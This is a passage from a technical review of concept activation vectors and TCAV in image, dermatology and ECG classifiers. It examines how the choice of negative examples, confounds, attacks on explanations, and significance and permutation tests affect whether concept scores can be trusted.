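Here z is the gradient for input x and Σ is the covariance of the CAV. For the difference of means, Σ follows from the spread of the two sets. The class's score is the average of Φ(κ × t(x)) over its inputs, where κ replaces α. Schnoor and colleagues single out two values of κ.

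With κ = 1, each vote is the probability that the input's true sensitivity is positive, given the data and a flat prior, which treats every value of that sensitivity as equally plausible beforehand. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the score has the same expected value as an average over s separate runs but is computed from only one CAV.

For example, suppose two zebra photographs have sensitivity scores of 0.5 and −0.1, each with a standard deviation of 0.25, so that t is 2 and −0.4. The ordinary votes are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. With κ = 1, the votes are 0.98 and 0.34, which average 0.66 because the evidence for the positive sign is much stronger than the evidence for the negative one. With κ set to match 16 runs, the votes are 0.70 and 0.46, which average 0.58.

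The matched vote has a lower variance than the average over runs that it approximates. That average depends on both the examples and how they happened to be divided into batches. Under the model, the matched vote equals the expected result over all possible batches that share the same pooled CAV, so it removes the noise from the division into batches. This reduces the variance by about a third for a neutral input and by about two fifths for the weakly positive input with 16 runs.

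The error in the next table is the mean squared difference between the vote and 1, which is the correct vote for an input with positive sensitivity.

| Use of 1,600 examples, μ/σ = 0.05 | Mean vote | Variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One CAV, ordinary vote | 0.98 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| 16 CAVs of 100, ordinary votes averaged | 0.69 | 0.013 | 0.109 |
| One CAV, smooth vote matched to 16 runs | 0.69 | 0.008 | 0.103 |
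| One CAV, smooth vote with κ = 1 | 0.92 | 0.017 | 0.023 |

Most of the error in the two middle rows comes from their low mean. The smoothing keeps that low mean by design, because it is meant to match the 16 runs. For this input, the smooth vote with κ = 1 is no more accurate than the ordinary vote from the same CAV, but it is more accurate for weaker inputs. At a quarter of the sensitivity, its error is 0.21, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary vote. For an exactly neutral input, its variance is 1/12 instead of 1/4.

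There is a strong case for using one large sample to estimate the share of inputs with a positive sensitivity. Several smaller runs make sense if the researcher mainly wants a result that can be reproduced with the same settings. They also provide the separate scores needed for the usual significance test.

### What the advice assumes

The argument for one large CAV applies most directly to the difference of means. If the batches are equal in size, the average of the batch CAVs is exactly the CAV from all the data. This isn't generally true of trained classifiers. A logistic regression on 100 examples may point in a different direction on average from one on 1,600, in which case the difference between them isn't only noise. The guarantee of lower variance also assumes normally distributed CAVs and a known covariance. Schnoor and colleagues note that the exact result need not hold when researchers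 estimate the covariance from data. That estimate is harder to make when a layer has many more activations than there are examples.

They also treat the positive set as a random sample and divide it among the batches along with the contrast set. Most TCAV studies instead reuse the same positive examples in every run, so a τ estimated from those runs leaves out the noise from the positive set. With 50 positive and 5,000 random examples of equal variance, τ is about ten times too small. A sensitivity score one standard deviation above zero should give a vote of 0.84, but would appear to be ten above and give a vote of practically 1.

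In many image studies, the size of the positive set matters more than how the random examples are divided, because the researcher can simply use more random photographs. When Wenkmann and Garreau varied the size of the positive set, larger sets generally gave steadier CAVs and sensitivity scores, but the TCAV scores were less predictable. They add that a large set can still represent the concept badly. The dispute over how to divide the random examples matters more in practice when both sets take a lot of work to produce, as with hand-written pairs of sentences.

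### The test on bird photographs

Schnoor and colleagues tested their method on CUB-200-2011, a set of bird photographs labelled with the birds' attributes. They trained a small non-linear network on the activations of a pretrained ResNet-18 to recognise the species, and repeated this with three random seeds. For ten attributes and ten species, they computed difference-of-means CAVs from 40, 160 or 400 examples, redrawing the examples 250 times in every setting. They used five equal batches to compute the average over runs.

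The matched smooth vote closely reproduced the mean of the five-run average and had the lowest variance of the four methods. The ordinary vote from a single CAV varied most, but its variance still fell as the number of examples grew, though more slowly than 1/N. This fits the figures of Wenkmann and Garreau, where scores from the difference of means levelled off much less than scores from trained classifiers. The choice of vote hardly affected the ranking of concepts, so researchers who only want to know which of several attributes matters most can probably use either kind.

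Nobody knows the true sensitivities in a real network, so Schnoor and colleagues judged accuracy against two reference CAVs built from a larger, separate set of examples. The pooled reference subtracts the mean of all the photographs without the attribute from the mean of all those with it. This direction may partly represent species, because some attributes are more common in some species than in others. The balanced reference takes the difference within each species, then averages the results.

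The smooth vote with κ = 1 predicted the signs of the pooled reference best, but the more cautious matched vote generally did better against the balanced reference. The vote with κ = 1 is a probability about the direction that the examples define, which here was the pooled direction, so it was somewhat overconfident when compared with the balanced reference.

For some of the smooth votes, the error relative to the balanced reference rose slightly as the number of examples grew. Schnoor and colleagues explain that the random noise had shrunk enough to expose the systematic difference between the two directions. The share of photographs with a positive sensitivity also differed considerably between the two references for many combinations of attribute and species, even though both used the same network and attribute labels.

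## What happens when a different kind of negative example is used?

Redrawing the random examples gives a new sample from the same population. Researchers also draw negatives from different populations, and in 2026 they still had no standard choice. *ConEx* (2026), a method for mapping which parts of an image matter to a classifier, takes the negatives for each concept from image regions that show other concepts. *A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI* (2026), which applies TCAV to networks that predict where species live, also compares concepts in pairs and ranks them by how often each one gets the higher score.

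Both choices make the result depend on which other concepts the researcher included. With the ConEx method, adding a concept to the list changes the contrast set for all the others, and therefore their CAVs. Pairwise comparison may not produce an overall ranking. When the CAV is a difference of means, a photograph's score for concept A relative to B is the dot product of its gradient with A's mean, minus the dot product with B's mean. The concepts can therefore be ranked for each photograph. If three photographs give the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a TCAV score of 2/3.

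### Random lesions or lesions without the feature

Nicolson and colleagues changed the kind of negative example while testing a ResNet-50 they had trained to tell melanomas from other skin lesions. Their concepts came from Derm7pt, a public collection in which experts labelled features such as streaks and vascular structures (visible blood vessels) as regular, irregular or absent. They used 70 images per concept and trained 30 CAVs for each concept, one per random seed.

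With random images as the contrast set, the CAVs for medical concepts classified only 50 to 65 per cent of test images correctly, where guessing would give 50. When Nicolson and colleagues instead used images labelled "absent" for the feature, accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 per cent. That was still well below the 80 to 90 per cent for three simple concepts unrelated to the lesion, such as a ruler in the picture.

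Accuracy improved, but the CAVs for opposite concepts were often more alike than those for unrelated concepts. Nicolson and colleagues had expected the CAVs for regular and irregular vascular structures to point in opposing directions, or at least to be less alike than those for unrelated concepts. Instead, the CAV for regular vascular structures had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the CAV for irregular ones, and zero or less with the CAV for every other concept. Other pairs of opposites often showed the same pattern, which disappeared when the contrast set consisted of random images. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the opposites had similar CAVs because they shared a contrast set.

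The geometry supports this explanation. Suppose the mean activations for regular, irregular and absent vessels form an equilateral triangle. If the negative examples are images with absent vessels, the CAVs for regular and irregular vessels point from the "absent" corner to the other two corners. They are 60 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is 0.5. If the negative examples are random images drawn equally from all three types, the CAVs point from the centre of the triangle instead. They are then 120 degrees apart, and their similarity is −0.5. Changing only the negative examples can therefore make the same two concepts look related or opposed.

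Despite these differences, the TCAV scores hardly changed. With either contrast set, many of the medical concepts had consistent scores across layers, and the irregular features scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. Nicolson and colleagues still trusted neither set of CAVs, because the ones from random images were too inaccurate, and the similarity between CAVs for opposite concepts suggested that the ones from "absent" images did not represent their labeled concepts.

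Their second reason somewhat overstates the problem with the CAVs themselves. Regular and irregular vessels are both vessels, so comparing each with lesions that have no vessels should give two directions with something in common. Such a CAV may accurately represent "regular vessels rather than no vessels", but it can't show whether the classifier responds to the regularity or to the vessels. Comparing regular vessels directly with irregular ones would address that question.

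The agreement between the two sets of TCAV scores is only weak evidence that either set is right, because the two contrast sets may share a confound. Dermatologists treat irregular features as signs of melanoma, so the positive images probably include more melanomas than either contrast set does. Both CAVs would then point partly from benign lesions towards malignant ones, and moving in that direction raises the melanoma output whether or not the classifier uses the named feature.

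One remedy is to take both sets from a single diagnosis. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends this for features that a network uses even though they have no real connection with the class. It states that all the samples usually need to come from the same class, so that the CAV doesn't also pick up the features that define the class. The balanced CAVs for birds in the previous section followed the same principle by using differences within each species. This approach leaves fewer images to choose from, which matters when there are only 70 to begin with.

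### Controls with a known answer

Nicolson and colleagues could not check their scores because nobody knew which features the melanoma classifier used. To address this, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, trained control classifiers to detect one skin feature each. A sound test should then find that feature. The training labels for these controls also require a contrast set, which is why the first attempt failed.

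For a feature called blue-whitish veil, the researchers used another model to score every image, then trained a control network to separate the top quarter of scores from the bottom quarter. But the veil is rare, and only 41 of 33,126 images scored 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. The two quarters therefore differed by just 0.33 standard deviations in veil, compared with 1.22 in vascular structures and 1.12 (in the other direction) in pigment network, so the control was more likely to learn about vessels than about the veil.

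TCAV still identified veil as the control's target in six of eight settings, which was enough to pass. Rahman and colleagues call this pass circular because the control's training labels and the CAV's examples both came from the veil scores. The labels and examples shared the same confounds, so the CAV matched what the network had learned even if neither the CAV nor the network represented the veil. A method can therefore pass this kind of check by reproducing the errors in its examples.

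The researchers then built matched controls for four other features. They paired each image that scored high on a feature with a low-scoring image that had the same diagnosis and similar scores on the six remaining features. The pairs differed by 2.14 to 4.17 standard deviations in the target feature and by at most 0.158 in any other. TCAV found the target in 11 of the 12 controls that used the ResNet-50 architecture and in none of the four that used vision transformers, so its failures seem to depend more on the architecture or the chosen layers than on the feature.

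The quality of the matches also depended on the scores used to make them. When Rahman and colleagues scored the images with a second model, some of the other features in the matched pairs differed by up to 0.90 standard deviations. Researchers who match examples by automatic labels should therefore check the balance with labels from a different source.

### Two collections for the same concept

In an earlier comparison, *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) changed the whole collection of examples. They computed CAVs for 32 concepts in a ResNet-18 that recognises scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields, once with images from the ADE20k collection and once with images from Pascal.

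The two CAVs for a concept were almost perpendicular. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.08 (0.078 in the paper's text, 0.087 in its table). It was 0.267 for "ceiling" and −0.024 for "rock". Yet both CAVs could detect their concept. The average AUC, the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it, was 92 per cent for ADE20k and 88 per cent for Pascal.

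Two classifiers can both be accurate and still learn dissimilar directions, because there are many ways to separate two groups in a layer with hundreds of activations. For example, most photographs of rocks might also show mountains in one collection and beaches in the other. Classifiers that use these surroundings can learn very different directions.

The positive examples changed along with the contrast set. Combining the positives from one collection with the negatives from the other wouldn't separate the two effects, because any difference in style between the collections could also affect the result. A better experiment would use the same rock photographs from one collection throughout and vary only which of its other photographs served as negatives.

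A difference in style cannot by itself explain the low similarity, at least for the difference of means. If every Pascal image had the same extra vector added to its activations, that vector would be in both the positive and negative means, and subtracting one from the other would remove it. Unless noise accounts for the gap, the two collections must differ in what accompanies the concept or in how the concept looks.

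Noise probably accounts for some of the low similarity. Dogs appear in 12 per cent of Pascal images but only 0.5 per cent of ADE20k images. With 60 per cent of each collection used for training, Pascal provides about 730 dog images and ADE20k about 60. The SVM results of Schmalwasser and colleagues also showed that CAVs from trained classifiers can vary considerably between draws from a single collection. The similarity between CAVs from two halves of Pascal would be a useful reference for the 0.08.

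Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing examples that resemble the network's training data. This makes the results more relevant to the network's normal inputs, but it doesn't remove confounds. If most zebras in the training data stand on grass, most zebras in a representative sample of that data will too.

### Training a CAV without the concept

Classification accuracy, the usual check on a CAV, is inadequate if it can't distinguish a CAV for rocks from a CAV for their surroundings. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested this by training CAVs without any examples of the concept. They used a ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object, with 50 positive and 50 negative images for each.

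To make such a CAV for horses, they first trained an ordinary one. They then ran it on more images without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as horses. Finally, they trained a second classifier to separate these false positives from ordinary negatives, using the false positives as the positive examples. They call the result a false-positive CAV.

The false-positive CAVs correctly classified an average of 74 per cent of real examples of the concept, compared with 81 per cent for the ordinary CAVs. The two CAVs for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, while the ordinary CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary CAVs rely heavily on features that merely accompany the concept.

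The similarity figure is weaker evidence against the ordinary CAV than it appears, because that CAV was used to select the false positives that trained the second one. In the earlier example of a layer with one coordinate for stripes and one for fabric, suppose the first CAV is perfectly aligned with stripes, at (1, 0). Its false positives are unstriped photographs that happen to have a high stripes activation. If the two activations are independent, the difference between these photographs and ordinary negatives also points along (1, 0). The false-positive CAV would then be accurate and nearly identical to the original, even though the original contained no confound. The second classifier was trained without striped photographs, but it still received information about stripes because a classifier trained on them selected its examples.

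The researchers got better evidence for confounds by cutting out the object, putting it in front of a random scene, and measuring accuracy on the resulting images, which they call hard accuracy. A CAV that recognises horses by their pasture should fail on these images. They also calculated a segmentation score, the share of the positive evidence for the concept that came from inside the object's outline.

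| How the CAV was computed | Ordinary accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Trained on object outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Trained on outlines, same weights at every position | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

The first two methods fall almost to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The CAVs trained on outlines start lower but lose less. Part of the drop may be due to the artificial images, since a horse pasted into a kitchen is unlike any of the network's training images. But that alone should have affected the methods more equally. The segmentation score of 16 per cent is harder to judge alone, because the score expected from evenly spread evidence depends on the size of the objects. An object that fills a tenth of the picture, for example, would receive a tenth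 of the evidence, so 16 per cent could be well above the expected score or below it.

Their third measure, augmentation robustness, tests whether a CAV ignores changes that leave the concept in place, such as flipping the image or removing its colour. For each image, the researchers take the change in activations Δz and compute

R = 1 − average of |v · Δz| ÷ ‖Δz‖

where v is the CAV, scaled to length 1. A score of 1 means that the change has no component along the CAV. All the methods scored above 0.9, but this is less impressive than it sounds. In a space with tens of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost any given change, so it would score above 0.99 without representing anything. The measure can expose a CAV that reacts strongly to irrelevant changes, but a high score doesn't show that the CAV represents its concept.

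False positives may be more useful in the contrast set than as imitation positives. When the CAV for stripes points along (1, 1), as it did with random contrasts, the highest-scoring photographs labelled unstriped will tend to show plain fabric. Adding them to the contrast set moves the CAV towards (1, 0), even if the researcher hadn't suspected fabric beforehand. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest this method, called hard negative mining, for future work. Someone would have to check the selected images, because they may also include striped photographs that the annotators missed, or fences and railings that share part of the concept.

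Mining would probably help trained classifiers more than the difference of means. If 99 of 100 positive examples contain a confound, the single exception barely changes their average, but a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that enlarging the training set improved accuracy for the trained classifiers but not for the difference of means, and they suggest that this difference in how the methods respond to rare examples is the likely reason. A few mined negatives would likewise have little effect on the average of a large contrast set.

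### What deliberate attacks show

Schnoor and colleagues asked how much someone could change the result by deliberately choosing a bad contrast set. In their attack on a ResNet-18 that classifies small photographs, they chose a sign for each of three classes and used optimisation to find a CAV that drove the classes' sensitivity scores away from those signs. By choosing different signs, they could move a class's TCAV score towards 0 or 1.

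As the striped fabric example showed, moving the contrast mean can reverse the sign of a sensitivity score. Even with the same contrast mean, scores for two classes can have different signs if the classes' gradients differ enough.

Schnoor and colleagues' attack operates on activations, so it doesn't show that a set of real photographs could produce every such result. They present it as a worst case and leave the robustness of CAVs in general to future work. But some ordinary photographs could have a similar effect. If the contrast set for stripes consisted of zebras, its mean activation would probably lie further in the direction that raises the zebra output than the mean activation for striped shirts and curtains. The sensitivity score for stripes could then be negative without any optimisation.

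Brown and Kvinge (2023), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, attacked the positive set instead, making small changes to the concept images so that the network's activations for them moved towards the average for unrelated images or for another concept. After such changes, stripes no longer appeared important for classifying zebras, and corgis appeared important for classifying honeycombs. Changes designed for one network also worked on two others with different architectures, except at one layer of one of them.

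When the test was repeated with 70 separate contrast sets of 50 random photographs each, the effect did not depend on which negatives were used. Redrawing the contrast set therefore does not protect against faulty positive examples, which can make every score wrong even when the scores agree closely.

A successful attack proves that a misleading set of examples exists, but not that researchers are likely to choose one by accident, since an attacker searches far more sets than the one or few that most researchers try. Brown and Kvinge report another result that is more relevant to ordinary use, which is that adding even random noise to the concept images changed the TCAV results. They take this as a sign that the method may be vulnerable to natural differences between the concept images and the network's training data.

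Researchers can also unintentionally produce a mild version of an attack by trying several contrast sets and reporting only the one with the clearest result. Suppose a concept has no effect, and its TCAV scores from different contrast sets are normally distributed around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of ten independent scores will then average about 0.65. Choosing the contrast set before seeing any scores, or reporting all ten scores, removes this bias.

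## When does a TCAV score differ from chance?

Reporting every score shows how much a concept's results vary, but not whether a score of 0.65 differs from chance. Kim and colleagues proposed a significance test to determine this.

The researcher trains many CAVs for the concept, typically 500, with the same positive set and new random examples each time. A two-sided t-test then compares the average of their TCAV scores with 0.5. The null hypothesis is that the scores would average exactly 0.5 over all possible draws of random examples. The p-value is the probability of an average at least this far from 0.5 if the null hypothesis is true. Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. They use two (m = 2), so a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.025.

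The test can remove unstable scores. At one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, "dotted" had a high TCAV score for zebras, but its CAVs failed the test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept for zebras. However, the test is much worse at removing stable scores that come from meaningless directions.

### More runs, smaller p-values

The t-statistic is the distance between the average score and 0.5, divided by the standard error:

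t = (average score − 0.5) ÷ (standard deviation ÷ √n)

where n is the number of runs. Suppose a concept's scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.10. After 10 runs, t is 0.63 and the p-value is about 0.54. After 500 runs with the same average and spread, t is 4.5 and the p-value is about 0.00001. The effect is as small as before, with 52 zebra photographs in 100 responding positively instead of 50. The analyst chooses n, and extra runs cost only computing time, so almost any average other than 0.5 can become significant.

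Although a negligible effect can pass the test after 500 runs, a large one can fail after only two. The example on Kim and colleagues' software page uses two random experiments. If two runs give scores of 0.8 and 0.9, t is 7, but the p-value is 0.09 because two scores are too few to estimate the spread reliably.

### Five hundred runs with one positive set

A t-test treats each run as a separate piece of evidence. The runs use different random examples, but all 500 share the same positive set of striped photographs, the same network and the same zebra photographs. The test can therefore show whether scores for this particular combination would average something other than 0.5. If the striped photographs are unusual in some way, every score reflects it.

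A fake concept shows how serious this is. Suppose the "concept" is a batch of random photographs, the same size as each contrast set and drawn from the same pool. If the CAV is a difference of means and the network is linear above the chosen layer, each CAV scores 0 or 1. A run scores 1 if the fake concept's mean activation raises the zebra output more than that run's contrast-set mean does.

The number of runs that score 1 is therefore the fake concept's rank among the contrast sets. All the batches come from the same pool, so every rank is equally likely. After 500 runs, the count is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 500, but the t-test result is non-significant only for counts from 229 to 271. The result is significant for 91 per cent of fake concepts, compared with 5 per cent for a sound test.

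| Number of runs | Fake concepts that are significant at 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 36% |
| 30 | 65% |
| 100 | 81% |
| 500 | 91% |

If the network is non-linear above the layer, the scores are less extreme, but more runs still measure the peculiarities of one positive set more precisely.

For a claim about the concept, the standard error should include the variation between positive sets:

standard error = √(σ_b² + σ_w²/n)

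Here σ_w is the standard deviation between runs with the same positive set, and σ_b is the standard deviation of the average score between positive sets. If both are 0.10, the standard error after 500 runs is 0.10, while the t-test uses 0.0045. The average of 0.52 is then a fifth of a standard error above 0.5. Researchers can estimate σ_b by collecting new concept images or, with less effort, by resampling the ones they have.

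### Comparing the concept with random pairs

Researchers often compare a concept's TCAV scores with scores from pairs of random sets instead of the fixed value of 0.5. The null hypothesis is then that CAVs trained on these pairs have the same average score as the concept's CAVs. Brown and Kvinge make a similar comparison with a magnitude score, which averages the sensitivity scores instead of counting how many are positive.

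For ordinary TCAV scores, this change usually makes little difference. Swapping the two random sets reverses the CAV, so a score of 0.8 becomes 0.2. If the sets are equal in size and come from the same pool, both orders are equally likely and the average score is 0.5. This explains why Nicolson and colleagues' null was often close to 0.5, and why Wenkmann and Garreau call 0.5 the value expected by chance from a random direction.

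The average score for random directions can still differ from 0.5 in some networks, because TCAV counts only sensitivity scores above zero. If a fifth of the zebra photographs have a gradient of exactly zero at the chosen layer, a random direction scores 0.4 on average. With enough runs, a t-test against 0.5 would then reject the null hypothesis for random directions too. Comparing the concept's scores with those from random pairs avoids this error.

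A more common problem is that individual random directions often score far from their average. In a network that is linear above the layer, they all score 0 or 1. A t-test against random pairs compares only the average scores. Suppose the random pairs' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the concept scores about 0.75 in each of 30 runs. The p-value is below 0.001, yet half of the random directions score at least as far from 0.5 as the concept does.

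Captum's tutorial uses a weaker version of this test and treats a p-value below 0.05 as evidence that the concept is important for the model's prediction. Its five neutral scores mirror the five for positive adjectives, so they add no information. Counting them as a second sample multiplies the t-statistic by √2 and doubles the degrees of freedom. A result with a correct p-value of 0.12 (t = 2 from five scores) would be reported as 0.02. The tutorial also computes each score from three sentences, so the only possible scores are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

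### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test compares the concept's score with the distribution of scores from meaningless directions. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, shuffle the labels that mark which examples show the concept, retrain the classifier and compute the score of the resulting direction, repeating this 500 times. The p-value is the share of these directions that score at least as far from neutral as the real one.

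The null hypothesis is that the labels carry no information, so every assignment of them was equally likely. Shuffling the labels changes both the positive set and the contrast set, so the null baseline includes the noise from both. Extra shuffles make the p-value more precise but don't push it towards zero. If half of the shuffled directions score at least as far from neutral as the concept direction, the p-value stays near 0.5 however many shuffles are run.

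Pfau and colleagues tested TCAV and their own method, RCAV, on two negative controls in GoogLeNet, pairs of concept and class that seemed unrelated. The pairs were colour with aprons and texture with great white sharks. TCAV's t-test gave a significant result every time, even after a Bonferroni correction. RCAV gave false positives in 5 per cent of the colour tests and 13 per cent of the texture tests before correction, and none after it.

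RCAV differs from TCAV in its score as well as its test. Instead of taking a gradient, it moves the activations a fixed distance along the CAV and records whether the class's probability rises or falls. Pfau and colleagues separated the two changes for the shark control, with these false positive rates before correction:

| Test | RCAV score | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation of the labels | 13% | 60% |
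| Comparison with uniformly random vectors | 40% | 80% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

Most of the improvement comes from the permutation test, but replacing only the t-test would have left TCAV at 60 per cent. Pfau and colleagues explain that scores from shuffled labels are not normally distributed and that the t-test underestimates their variance. This fits the fake-concept example, where the scores of meaningless directions varied far more between positive sets than between redraws.

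The evidence comes from very few tests. The percentages are consistent with 20 tests for colour (four colours at five layers) and 15 for texture (three textures at five layers), which would make 5 per cent one false positive and 13 per cent two. The 35 tests are not independent, because each concept appears at five layers of one network. Even if they were, finding no false positives after correction would be compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 8 per cent.

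The controls also may not be true negatives. Pfau and colleagues chose them by intuition, and a classifier that has to distinguish sharks from other animals may well respond to texture. If so, some of the 60 per cent could be correct detections, and RCAV's lower rate could partly reflect missed effects. Pfau and colleagues considered using an untrained network, where the right answer is known, but CAVs are often less accurate there, so a low error rate might not carry over to trained networks.

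The permutation test can also miss real effects near the output. If the network is linear above the chosen layer, the concept and every shuffled direction score either 0 or 1. These scores are all equally far from neutral, so the p-value is 1 for any concept. Under the t-test, however, any concept is significant if all its runs give the same score. Brown and Kvinge's magnitude score would be a better choice at such layers, provided that all the CAVs have the same length, because it can distinguish a strong effect from a weak one with the same sign.

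### How many shuffles and how many hypotheses?

The number of null directions limits how small the p-value can be. If the concept is meaningless, its score is equally likely to take any rank when pooled with K null scores, so it ranks first with probability 1/(K + 1). This is the smallest valid p-value, which is 0.032 with 30 null directions and 0.002 with 500. The formula used by Pfau and colleagues leaves out the 1 that counts the concept's own score, so it can give a p-value of zero, which is too low for any finite number of shuffles.

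This limit matters most when a researcher tests many hypotheses. A Bonferroni correction for 20 tests lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0025, which requires at least 399 null directions per test. For 100 tests, the minimum is 1,999. Testing more layers therefore requires more tests and more null directions per test, and Pfau and colleagues note that the worst-case computing time grows with the square of the number of layers.

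Stopping the test early can save much of this time. With 500 shuffles and a threshold of 0.0025, a concept can't be significant once two shuffled directions have scored at least as far from neutral as the concept did, because the p-value is then at least 2/500, or 0.004. Pfau and colleagues stop when a null result is certain, and report that this makes their method 250 times faster than TCAV in the best case and four times faster on average.

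The correction has to cover every hypothesis the researcher tested. A study of ten concepts, five layers and four classes involves 200 tests. Kim and colleagues' correction uses m = 2, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.025. At that threshold, a valid test would still give about five false positives if none of the concepts mattered. A full Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.00025. This keeps the chance of even one false positive to at most 5 per cent, but makes weak effects hard to detect.

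Researchers can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and counts the first k results as significant. This suits exploratory work, where a few false positives among many real effects do little harm.

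Neither correction makes an invalid test valid. The t-test's error rate on the apron and shark controls stayed at 100 per cent after correction because its uncorrected p-values were far too small.

### Bets and probabilities

A t-test assumes that the researcher fixed the number of runs in advance. Someone who checks the p-value after every batch and stops when it falls below 0.05 will get too many false positives. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) uses a test that allows such checking.

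One test uses a null hypothesis about images instead of CAVs. It states that an image's projection onto the concept vector, which measures how much of the concept the image contains, is statistically independent of the network's output for the class. The test takes two images and swaps their projections. If the null hypothesis is true, the swapped pairs have the same distribution as the original ones. Otherwise, a function learned from earlier images can distinguish them.

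The researcher starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on that function at each step:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + stake × payoff)

The stake and the payoff are both between −1 and 1. If the null hypothesis is true, the game is fair, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The researcher can therefore reject the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level whenever the wealth reaches 20. For example, with a stake of 0.5 and a steady payoff of 0.4, the wealth grows by 20% at each step and passes 20 after 17 steps.

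Stronger dependence usually leads to earlier rejection, so Teneggi and Sulam rank concepts by how long the test takes to reject. When they test several concepts, they raise the wealth required for rejection. With 20 concepts, the first rejection requires a wealth of 400, the second 200 and the third 133. This controls the false discovery rate however the concepts are related.

Each new image, unlike a new set of random examples, adds evidence about how the network behaves on that population. But an output can depend statistically on a concept without being sensitive to it. Suppose the network uses only grass to compute the zebra output, and stripes and grass tend to appear together. The projection onto stripes then predicts the output even though moving along the stripes direction has no effect on it. Teneggi and Sulam offer a conditional test that checks whether a concept adds information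 beyond the others. In their example, "stick" may stop predicting the label "dog" once "tail" and "paws" are taken into account. The test helps only if the researcher has listed the right other concepts.

The betting test takes the concept vector as given, so its guarantee doesn't cover errors in the vector. In models that process both images and text, the vector can come from the concept's name, without a contrast set.

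α-TCAV deals with errors in the vector more directly, since its vote with κ = 1 is the probability that an input's true sensitivity is positive. For a fake concept the true sensitivity is zero, and the vote is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It exceeds 0.95 one time in 20, just as a valid one-sided p-value would fall below 0.05 one time in 20. This works only if the estimated noise includes the positive set.

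Schnoor and colleagues warn against treating a class's inputs as independent when estimating the uncertainty of their average vote, because all the inputs share one CAV. If 100 zebra photographs had the same gradient, they would all give the same vote, and an average of 0.95 would be no stronger evidence than a single vote of 0.95.

### Retraining the network

A significant result for one trained network may not hold for another with the same architecture and data. Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?* with a small network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from ten-second stretches of heart recordings. They examined three concepts (irregular timing, abnormal beats and closeness to a change of rhythm) at three layers.

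In the original network, eight of the nine combinations were significant. Jennah and colleagues then built the CAVs only from stretches without atrial fibrillation, so that the label could not be a confound. Six results stayed the same, one changed sign, one lost significance and one gained it.

Jennah and colleagues repeated the controlled analysis on four more networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. Four of the nine combinations had significant effects in opposite directions in different networks. They count three others as replicated and two as inconclusive. But one of the three was not significant in the original network, so by their rule only two replicated. These were irregular timing and abnormal beats at the earliest layer.

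Their significance test probably contributed to the conflict. For each network they trained 200 CAVs per combination and 200 null CAVs, then ran a permutation test that shuffled the finished scores between the two groups, rather than shuffling the example labels and retraining. The test compares the groups' average scores, so its p-values shrink as the number of CAVs grows, as in a t-test. Jennah and colleagues drew new positive examples for each CAV, which accounts for some of the noise that a fixed positive set would hide, but a trivial difference can still become significant with enough CAVs.

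If the directions were meaningless, each network's sign would be equally likely to be positive or negative, and all five would agree one time in 16. Across nine combinations, we would expect about 0.6 such agreements, but there were three. This is some evidence of a shared effect, though the nine combinations are related and the study covers one small network and one dataset. For a single concept, a two-sided sign test can't reach the 0.05 level with five networks, but it can with six if they all agree (p = 1/32).

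How much retraining matters depends on the claim. If a hospital is auditing the one network it uses, a different result in a retrained copy doesn't refute the original finding. Testing a claim that networks of this kind rely on irregular timing requires several retrained copies. The sample size is then the number of networks, however many CAVs the researcher trains in each.

### A stable direction for the wrong concept

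All these tests can correctly reject their null hypotheses even when the CAV represents something other than its label, such as the fabric in the striped photographs. If the network responds to fabric, the permutation test gives a small p-value because the labels indicate which photographs show fabric. Retrained networks are also likely to agree if the training data leads them all to use fabric. Schnoor and colleagues similarly note that α-TCAV's smoothing accounts for noise in the CAV but cannot remove a confound from the direction.

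Testing more examples can detect such an error, but repeating the runs cannot. Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV entangled with a second concept if images of that concept project further along it than images without it. For example, if a CAV labelled "striped" also represents "red", plain red objects will project further along it than plain objects of other colours. A researcher can check this directly, but only for concepts they think to test.

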